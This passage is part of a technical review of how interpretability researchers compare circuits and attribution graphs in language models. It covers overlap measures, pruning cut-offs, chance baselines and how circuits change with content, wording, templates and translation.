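Edge overlap is a stricter measure than feature overlap, because two graphs can share an edge only if they share the features at both ends. If two equally large graphs each share 70% of their features with the other, and edges are spread evenly over the features, only about 49% of the edges in each graph connect two shared features. The feature overlap is then 0.54, but the edge overlap can't be higher than about 0.32, even if every possible shared edge is present. A low edge overlap alongside a moderate feature overlap is therefore partly due to the unshared features. To test whether the connections themselves have changed, one can measure what proportion of the edges between shared features appear in both graphs.

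### The effect of pruning

Papers prune their graphs in different ways, so their overlap figures aren't comparable. Birardi and Paulo generated graphs with thresholds of 80% for nodes and 85% for edges, then kept the features that made up 95% of the cumulative influence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes keeping the features behind 80% of the effect on the output and the edges behind 95%. The vision-language study instead removed every edge below a fixed size.

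Scores near a cut-off can also land above it on one prompt and below it on another, and in practice scores vary a lot between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of individual edges between components in GPT-2 small and found that, for a typical edge, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. They point out that the selection step can turn modest fluctuations in scores into large differences between circuits.

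Most of the features active on a prompt have little to do with the answer. Many respond to common words or grammar, so comparing all active features would avoid the cut-off but raise the overlap between almost any two English sentences. A better check is to take the features in one pruned graph and see which are active at all on the other prompt. If a feature missing from the other graph is active there but fell below the cut-off, the two prompts differ in how much it contributes. If it is inactive, the model handled the second prompt without it. Repeating the comparison at two or three cut-offs shows whether the result depends on the one chosen.

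The tracing method also has to stay the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of components that were the same size and came from the same task but were found by different discovery methods, and their edge overlap was only 0.25 to 0.60. Méloux and colleagues changed settings within one family of methods, and in one case the new circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the most typical circuit for the task. Tracing a paraphrase with different settings could therefore make a circuit seem not to transfer even when the model processed both prompts the same way.

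### Chance and unequal sizes

An overlap "significantly above chance" is a very weak result, because even a small overlap can meet that standard. If two graphs each have k = 200 features chosen at random from N = 10,000 candidates, the formula for the random null, k / (2N − k), gives an expected overlap of 0.01, or about 4 shared features. The standard deviation is about 2 shared features, so two graphs that share 10 features are three standard deviations above chance, with an overlap of less than 0.03.

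The right value of N is also unclear. The dictionary that Birardi and Paulo used has about 2.5 million features, which would put the chance level for graphs of 200 features at 0.00004. But most of those features would never be active on a question about state capitals, while some are active on nearly every sentence. If half of each 200-feature graph consisted of the same 100 features and the other half were chosen at random from 10,000 others, two graphs for unrelated prompts would share about 101 features out of 299, an overlap of 0.34. The formula doesn't account for this, so overlap with graphs for unrelated questions is a more useful baseline.

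When two graphs differ in size, their overlap can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. If one graph has 100 features and the other has 400, the overlap is highest when the larger graph contains all of the smaller one, which gives 100 / 400 = 0.25. The Dallas and Oakland graphs are close enough in size for this limit not to matter, since it is 203 / 210 = 0.97.

Mahale (2026) shows in *Explanation Multiplicity* that circuit size can badly distort an average overlap. Mahale searched for circuits of components in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using thousands of combinations of defensible analysis settings. The 7,561 usable results had a median edge overlap of 4%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are almost disjoint, but notes that the mean overlap of 14% is about 45 times the chance level for circuits of 200 edges out of 32,491.

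But the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. There were 2,492 of the smallest size and 2,067 of the largest, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap of more than 0.001 with one of 10,000. Such pairs make up 18% of all the comparisons. Across all sizes, the difference in size alone keeps the overlap below 0.04 in about 47% of pairs. The median therefore mostly reflects the spread of sizes and is weak evidence of whether the settings led to the same edges. The overlap expected by chance also varies with size, and for two random circuits of 10,000 edges it would be 0.18, higher than the mean Mahale observed.

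Mahale does examine the effect of size on a different measure. Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Across all sizes, pairs of statements disagreed more often for the discovered circuits (73%) than for random ones (68%). Among circuits of the same size, they disagreed less often for the discovered circuits (27%) than for random ones (42%).

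The simplest remedy is to compare the same number of top-ranked features from each graph, and to repeat this at several cutoffs. If the graphs really differ in size, it helps to report two proportions instead of one Jaccard figure. For the graphs of 100 and 400 features, 100% of the smaller graph appears in the larger and 25% of the larger appears in the smaller. Readers can then see that the second prompt's graph contains every feature in the first plus 300 more, which they could not tell from the Jaccard overlap of 0.25 alone.

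Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 across resampled data as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own circuits averaged 0.561 on that test. The threshold is for edges between components in circuits averaged over many prompts, so there is no good reason to apply it to two feature graphs that each come from a single prompt.

### Comparing scores instead of sets

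A cut-off is unnecessary if one compares the scores themselves. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls the full set of scores a "soft circuit". It gives every edge e between components a number,

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L measures the model's error and the average runs over a set of prompts. In practice Sun estimates these numbers with gradients. To compare two kinds of prompt, Sun ranks all the edges by score for each kind and computes Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model's "circuit stability" on a task is the average ρ over pairs of subtasks, and where there are several ways to divide up the task, the lowest average counts.

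Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, using numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 kinds of problem according to the length of each number. Sun linked two kinds if their soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, and the problems fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order. When adding a six-digit number and a two-digit number, it solved 70% of problems with the six-digit number first, but only 47% with the two-digit number first.

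The model Phi-1.5 showed a similar pattern on logical expressions. When an expression contained only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets changed the soft circuit significantly and lowered accuracy by 40%, even though the brackets didn't change the correct answer. When an expression contained "and" or "or", where brackets can change the answer, the soft circuits also differed, but accuracy was much less affected. Sun concludes that greater stability isn't always better and that the desirable amount depends on the task.

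In a third experiment, Sun found that asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B to reason step by step made their soft circuits more stable across five "subtasks" of questions about sports. However, these subtasks were random portions of one dataset, so the experiment measures variation between samples, as Sun acknowledges. It is therefore closer to a split-half ceiling than to a test of transfer between kinds of question.

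These results make it plausible that a model whose circuit changes without good reason will also make more mistakes, but the evidence is a correlation on a few tasks, and it concerns components. Rank correlation can also depend as much on the order of unimportant edges as on the order of important ones, and most of the Gemma model's more than 79,000 edges are probably unimportant. The number of groups depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 kinds of addition problem formed a single group, and most of the separate groups emerged between 0.58 and 0.79.

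Comparing edge scores can lead to the same conclusion as comparing sets of selected edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compares single-prompt circuits by both the ranking of all edges and the Jaccard overlap of the selected ones. In GPT-2 small, both methods separated the subject-verb agreement prompts into the same two groups of templates. A difference that also appears in the full ranking can't be caused only by the cut-off used to select edges.

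Attribution graphs are harder to compare by rank, because nearly all features are inactive on both prompts and would tie at zero. If we rank only the features found in at least one graph, two graphs with no features in common would have a strongly negative correlation instead of one near zero, because every feature would have a positive score in one graph and zero in the other. The weighted Jaccard overlap avoids both problems and is probably the better choice for feature graphs.

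With many prompts, one can instead count how often each feature recurs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* does this for graphs that explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Part of that difference comes from how the features were selected, since a feature that rarely appears can't predict much. A feature can also recur without being specific to the concept. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a film review.

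### Overlap across many questions

Birardi and Paulo extended their comparison to 97 entities in four domains. The questions ask for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company behind a product, and a painter's first name.

| Domain | Entities | Pairs | Mean overlap | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
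| US states | 50 | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Books | 21 | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Products | 14 | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 12 | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

The table compares different entities, although Birardi and Paulo present these figures as evidence of "feature stability across prompt phrasings". They traced five differently worded prompts for each entity and asked whether the same features appeared. But the number of pairs in the table matches comparisons between entities. Fifty states form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the other three counts match 21, 14 and 12 entities in the same way. Comparing the five wordings of each question with one another would have produced ten pairs per entity, or 500 for the states. The paper also refers to 1,592 "entity pairs".

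The figure of 0.465 therefore measures how much the features for one state overlap with those for another, with each state's features apparently pooled over the five wordings. It does not measure the overlap between two wordings of one question, which can be very different. If every graph contains 60 features for the general task, 40 for the entity and 100 for the particular wording, two wordings of the same question share 100 features out of 300, an overlap of 0.33. Two entities, each pooled over five wordings, share the 60 task features and all 500 wording features out of 640, an overlap of 0.88, even though their answers differ and rewording the question replaces half of each graph.

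The results are still useful for comparing neighbouring questions. Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair, at about the 93rd percentile for pairs of states, so their overlap of 0.56 isn't typical of state capitals in general. The overlap also falls from early to late layers in every domain, as one would expect if early features mostly respond to the words of the template and late features promote the answer. The decline is weakest for paintings, which have slightly more overlap in the middle layers than in the early ones, and Birardi and Paulo can't explain why.

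A fall in overlap in late layers would be more worrying for paraphrases than for neighbouring questions, whose different answers require some late features to change. Paraphrases have the same answer, so their late features should mostly stay the same, while the early ones may change with the wording. Averaging over the whole graph hides the difference between these patterns, which is a good reason to report overlap by layer.

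The confidence intervals in the paper are probably too narrow. For the states, the interval runs from 0.462 to 0.468, about as wide as it would be if all 1,225 pairs were independent. But each state appears in 49 of those pairs, so one unusual graph affects 49 results. Mahale faced the same problem and resampled whole analyses instead of pairs. The equivalent here would be to resample states.

Birardi and Paulo report that individual features activated consistently across prompt variants, with a stability score above 0.90 in every domain. A feature was most active on the same token in 85% to 98% of cases, and on the same type of token (a grammatical word or a content word) in 93% to 99%. This suggests that a feature usually keeps its meaning when the wording changes, but it doesn't show how many of the features in one wording's graph also appear in another's. Measuring that would require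 comparing the five graphs for each entity with one another, then comparing those overlaps with the overlap between graphs for different entities in the same wording.

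## How much of a circuit recurs when content, wording or format changes

When only the content of a prompt changes, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks recur almost completely, but circuits made of neurons or learned features mostly don't. The effect of rewording is less settled. In some experiments, rewording changes a circuit no more than drawing a new sample of prompts does, while in others the circuits for two sentence templates share almost nothing.

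### New content in the same task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured circuit recurrence on six tasks in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task.

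They scored every unit with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the original prompt and a contrasting one. The top 10% of units form the prompt's circuit, and the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits form the task circuit. Li and Subramani then compute

Reuse = average over all prompts i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

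where S is the task circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i. If a prompt's circuit has 40 units and 30 of them belong to the task circuit, its reuse is 75%.

Across models and tasks, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. A second scoring method, relevance patching, gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Stricter definitions of the task circuit lowered both figures. When a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit, mean reuse with EAP-IG fell to 38.5%. Neuron reuse was close to zero even when a neuron had to appear in only 85% of the prompts' circuits.

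Neuron reuse of 3.9% is still far above chance. If each circuit were a random tenth of the model's neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits.

The measure can also make recurrence look lower than it is. Suppose each prompt's circuit for a task contains a random 400 of the same 1,000 neurons. Two circuits then share about 160 neurons, or 40% of each. But each neuron appears in only about 40% of the circuits, so the task circuit is empty and the reuse is zero. Two prompts' circuits can therefore share much more than 3.9% of their neurons even when the reuse is 3.9%.

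Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. The last column of the table compares the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit. It gives the difference as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| Parts of the circuit | Reuse | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
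| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |

Features recurred somewhat more than neurons, but most of the difference comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the other five tasks, the averages work out to about 13% for features and 10% for neurons. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the sets differ in size and in how they were selected. The top 10% of neurons is about 24,000 units per prompt. For features, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of those whose activation differs between the prompt and its contrasting prompt, which is only about 1,000 to 3,000.

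Feature splitting could explain some of the low reuse, so Li and Subramani tested dictionaries four times as large on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. Dictionary size therefore seems to matter little in this range, but the smaller dictionaries, with about 16,000 features per layer, may already split many concepts.

The features that recur may not produce the answer. On indirect-object sentences, ablating the 256 features in the task circuit left the model's accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Some of the name-selecting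 features have to differ because the names differ. The second ablation also removed at least four times as many features, so part of its larger effect may be general damage to the model.

Birardi and Paulo seem to find more recurrence than this, with two US states sharing about 63% of their features on average. But they kept only the most influential features and compared pairs of states directly, without requiring a feature to appear in half of all prompts.

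### Parts that recur in every task

High reuse is informative only if circuits for other tasks differ, and component circuits differ little between tasks. With EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. Across all five models, ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points, and different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for the two sets of science questions.

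Much of the high reuse follows from how few components there are. Gemma-2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 24 components. For addition, an average of 23.7 of the 24 were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22 of them, whatever the prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has more heads, the addition circuits contained all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads.

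Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that appear in all six of Llama's task circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of the heads mainly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in language models and has little to do with any particular question.

Reuse doesn't seem to track how well a model has learned a task, either. In OLMo-2-1B's training checkpoints, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, even though the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training. If high reuse meant that the model had acquired a general method, reuse should have risen as the model learned.

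A few components appear to be specific to one task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components found in the addition circuit and not in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, the same kind of ablation hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

Coarse circuits therefore recur largely because they contain parts that the model uses for everything, while finer circuits are specific to a task but vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani think the widely shared parts may be worth studying for their own sake, since a model that can apply the same retrieval operation in many contexts should generalise better. But these parts can't explain what is distinctive about addition. Someone who reports that 90% of a component circuit recurs should also report how much of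 it recurs on an unrelated task. For a feature circuit, it is more useful to test whether the recurring features affect the answer.

The choice of scoring method can matter more than the choice of task. The component circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### Rewording when circuits average over many prompts

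Méloux and colleagues measured how rewording affects circuits found by averaging each edge's score over a whole dataset. They used EAP-IG to score edges between components, and changed the dataset by resampling it with replacement (bootstrapping), generating new prompts of the same kind, or replacing prompts with paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits for the two tasks on which they ran all three tests.

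| Task and model | Resampled | Freshly generated | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a later year, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Naming a later year, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

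The paper's own averages are 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799. The first two include subject-verb agreement, for which Méloux and colleagues did no paraphrasing, so the means in the table are a fairer comparison.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning and wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. Oddly, though, resampling changed the circuits much more than fresh prompts did. Two bootstrap samples from the same dataset share many prompts, so their circuits should be about as similar as those from two fresh datasets of the same size.

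Their error rates, which measure how often a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's, suggest that this gap comes from a difference between the experiments. For indirect-object prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, the error rate was 66% with resampling, 15% with fresh prompts and 16% with paraphrases. Resampling alone shouldn't quadruple the error, so the experiments probably differed in some other way, such as where the prompts came from.

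Comparing paraphrases with fresh prompts is safer, and in that comparison rewording made no consistent difference. On indirect-object prompts, the overlaps for paraphrases and fresh prompts are within 0.02 of each other in all three models. On the other task, paraphrasing lowered the overlap by 0.10 in one model and raised it by 0.34 in the other, which looks more like noise than an effect of wording. Many of these circuits are also tiny. In the instruction-tuned Llama, they had between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the settings. If two seven-edge circuits share six edges, their overlap is only 6 / 8 = 0.75.

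These results agree with the average effect of rewording the instruction in the rating experiment by Feldhus and colleagues. Renaming the labels had a larger effect in that experiment, and they think some of the circuit's position-specific edges depend on the labels themselves. If so, a prompt with different labels would lose those edges even if the model rates the text in the same way.

Averaging over mixed templates can hide differences between prompts, both here and in a split-half test. Two average circuits can match almost perfectly even when neither describes how the model handles any single prompt.

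Circuits for single prompts avoid this problem, but they are noisier. When Méloux and colleagues used gradients to estimate the effects of edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often larger than its mean. With exact effects, it was about half the mean. Some of the variation between single-prompt circuits therefore comes from the estimate, not the model.

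### Single prompts in different templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced prompts one at a time with a method designed to reduce this noise. It moves the input in small steps from the contrasting prompt x₀ to the original prompt and gives each activation a on an edge the score

Σₖ ∂M/∂a(xₖ) · (a(xₖ₊₁) − a(xₖ)),

where M measures the model's preference for the correct answer and xₖ is the input after k steps. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. This can give the wrong result if the activation changes mostly where the gradient is small.

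Suppose the gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, and an activation rises from 0 to 10 entirely in the second half, so it has no effect on the answer. EAP-IG would give it a score of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the new method would give it zero. Wu and colleagues prove that their scores rank edges correctly when the edges' effects simply add up. EAP-IG does not guarantee this. They also found that circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much under their method as under EAP-IG.

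They then scored every edge between GPT-2 small's components on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. They made all the circuits the same size, large enough for the average faithfulness score to be within about 0.2 of perfect, and compared every pair. The circuits split into two template groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template when they tested Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, and when they used indirect-object sentences. For those sentences in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the total, did not reach the faithfulness target.

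The agreement templates differ in syntax as well as wording, so they don't test paraphrasing. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb must agree with "senators", so the model has to carry information about number across several words and past another plural noun, "shows". In "The teachers the parent", the verb must agree with "parent", which is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. The model may well use different attention heads for the two prompts, even though the same grammatical rule applies to both.

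Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". They argue that a task can have an unlimited number of templates, and researchers can trace only some of them. If each template can activate a different circuit, an intervention based on the known circuits may not work on a new template. In one of their examples, a circuit found on one prompt pushed the model towards the wrong verb form on another.

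This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The agreement dataset has 15 sentence frames, each with a singular and a plural version, but the circuits formed only two groups. If most new templates fall into an existing group, a few circuits could cover most of the task, even if the number of templates is unlimited. Low overlap alone also doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism. The harder problem, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has a principled way to predict which templates share a circuit.

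One proposal is to define a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Tasks defined this way would fit the model's behaviour better than human categories do, but a circuit would then transfer to every prompt in its task by definition. Researchers would still have to find out which prompts those are.

Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits for the same task as a weakness of current models, because one rule covering every template would represent the data more compactly. They therefore tested whether sparse training encourages models to merge their circuits. They used small models that other researchers had trained on computer code while keeping most weights at zero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The other was to continue correctly after "else", which needs a colon and a new line, or after "elif", which needs a condition.

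The table shows the average overlap between circuits for prompts in different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the model's edges, so two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03.

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |
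| 3.7 million nonzero weights, activations also sparse | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is the closest match to the dense model in overall performance, and it shows no more overlap than the dense model. Among the sparse models, the overlap between templates rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, but so does the overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks. A model with fewer connections may use each of them for more purposes, so the increase isn't good evidence that it has learned one rule for all templates.

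However, none of these figures is close to zero. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.31 share about 47% of their edges. In these models, a new template changes roughly half of the circuit, much less than in GPT-2 small, where it changes almost all of it.

### Name order and surface wording

Templates usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused a circuit to change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) separates name order from wording by using indirect-object prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings. The answer is the first name in one order, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the second name in the other, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

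Their tracing method, ACC++, looks for what causes an attention head to attend from one token to another. Before normalisation, the attention score is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a fixed matrix computed from the head's weights. The method works in four steps:

- It splits Ω into separate directions (its singular vectors), each of which is a possible channel for information from earlier components.
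- It calculates how much each earlier component contributes to the attention through each direction.
- It removes the largest contributions one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold, and records those it removed as "signals".
- It repeats the process for the attention heads that sent the signals.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no contrasting prompt, so testing a paraphrase doesn't require rewording a second prompt. Its circuits are incomplete, though, because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

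Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly and compared the circuits by the connections they contain and the directions those connections use. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one group for each order of the names, with no clear subgroups for surface wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups that matched the wording.

A paraphrase test that only replaced "While" with "Then" would make GPT-2's circuit look very stable and miss the change that affects it most. The same test would make Pythia's circuit look fragile. Test prompts that are adequate for one model may not be for another, even on the same task, so it is better to vary order and wording separately and report both results.

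Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit from each of GPT-2's two groups to see what changes with the order of the names. Many signals were similar in both. The main exception was at attention head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), which copies the correct name to the output in both circuits. The signals that direct its attention arrived at the same token in both, but their cosine similarity was negative, meaning that they pointed in partly opposite directions.

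In the example with Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". This mechanism can't work when the answer is the first name. In the example with Justin and Daniel, head 9.9 instead receives signals with vaguer labels, which describe words that complete a sequence or mirror an earlier part of the sentence.

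The evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence for this account of what they mean. The grouping of circuits doesn't depend on the labels, which language models wrote. Language models also helped to choose which paths to show. In a larger automated test, only 63% of the labels for GPT-2's signals did significantly better than chance at identifying the texts on which the signal was strongest.

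A list of components would include head 9.9 in both circuits but would not show that its input had changed. Attribution graphs that freeze attention might not show this change either.

### Translation

Franco and colleagues also translated the indirect-object prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the resulting circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the circuit for an English sentence was usually closer to that for a French sentence with the names in the same order than to that for an English sentence with the names reversed.

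The components were largely the same across languages, but the signals between them often differed. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than those of other languages, so Franco and colleagues tested whether related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they compared the average distance between circuits with published measures of how far apart the languages are in syntax and ancestry. The correlations were 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, and in Gemma-2 2B they were 0.80 and 0.84.

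Four languages give only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. The evidence is weaker still because Spanish, French and Portuguese are Romance languages and English is not. A strong correlation with ancestry could therefore mostly reflect a difference between the three pairs that include English and the three that don't. Related languages also share more spellings, which could make some signals similar even if the model had learned no grammar common to both.

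In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features are shared across languages. They took paragraphs on a range of topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded every feature active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of features at each layer. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which shows how much overlap comes from features active on almost any text.

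Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more, as would be expected if the model converts words into concepts and later back into words. An average over all layers would therefore understate how much of the processing is shared, because a prompt and its translation must have different input and output words.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Similar spelling can't explain that increase, because Chinese doesn't use the Latin alphabet.

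These figures cover all active features, including many that would never appear in a pruned graph, so they don't show how much of a particular circuit survives translation. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs for "The opposite of 'small' is" give more direct evidence, though only for one question. The graphs for the English, French and Chinese versions shared features for smallness and for opposites. These combined with features for the prompt's language to produce the word for "large" in that language.

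## Why different graphs can do the same work

When two circuits share few edges, as Wu and colleagues found for different agreement templates, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the tracing method may have produced two descriptions of the same one. This can happen because the method searches for a circuit that passes a test, and many circuits can pass the same test.

### How a search chooses between near-equals

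Models often have several pathways that support the same answer, so removing one changes the output little. Suppose a search keeps removing edges as long as the answer margin stays at 5 or above. Edge A contributes 4 to the margin, and edges B and C contribute 2 each. If the search tries B first, it removes B, which lowers the margin to 6, and then has to keep C. If it tries C first, it removes C and keeps B. The two possible circuits, A with C and A with B, share one edge out of three, an overlap of only 1/3, although they describe the same model on the same prompt.

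ACDC, a widely used automatic method, works in this greedy way. It moves from the model's last layer to its first and permanently removes each edge if patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so these differences are not evidence of how the model handles different prompts.

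Attribution graphs avoid this particular problem, because their pruning step scores every node once, although near-ties at the cutoff still matter.

### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether differences between circuits matter when the task and the form of the prompt stay fixed and only the frequency of the words varies. Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word.

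The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and matched the bands for word length. Every prompt uses words from a single band. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to the words' frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models. This produced 75 circuits, each made of edges between components.

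| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models. In Pythia-1.4B, an average of only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. On their own, these figures could be evidence that large models have special circuitry for rare words.

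### The transfer matrix

The last two columns of the table suggest the opposite. They summarise a transfer matrix in which each row is a circuit, each column is the set of test prompts from one condition, and each entry is the circuit's score on those prompts. The diagonal holds each circuit's score on its own condition. If the conditions relied on different mechanisms, the diagonal scores would be much higher than the rest.

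The researchers also compared copying prompts with and without the ten words in the middle, which gives a matrix small enough to show in full. These are the accuracies for Pythia-160M:

| | Tested without the ten words | Tested with the ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without them | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with them | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

Circuits are best compared on the same prompts, since one set of prompts may be harder than another. The circuit from the longer prompts did better than the other circuit even on the shorter prompts, so the circuit from the shorter prompts seems to be weaker in general rather than specialised. On average, the circuits scored 87.6% on their own condition and 84.7% on the other, a difference of only 2.9 points. The two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.54.

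However, averages can hide poor transfer in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word ones. That is plausible, but it still means a circuit found on common words can miss part of how the model copies rare ones.

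The researchers grouped edges by the number of conditions they appeared in. The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance in every model above 70M. Edges found in only one condition therefore contributed almost nothing, and 87% to 93% of them appeared in just one of the three samples for that condition.

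Most of these edges were also marginal choices. The researchers ranked all edges with a separate gradient-based method, and 59% to 84% of the edges found in only one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. The edges common to all conditions ranked well above that cutoff. We would expect this pattern if greedy pruning were choosing between near-equal candidates.

The researchers also report a "transfer efficiency" for edges that they describe as specific to one band. They add these edges to the common core and compute

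TE = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition.

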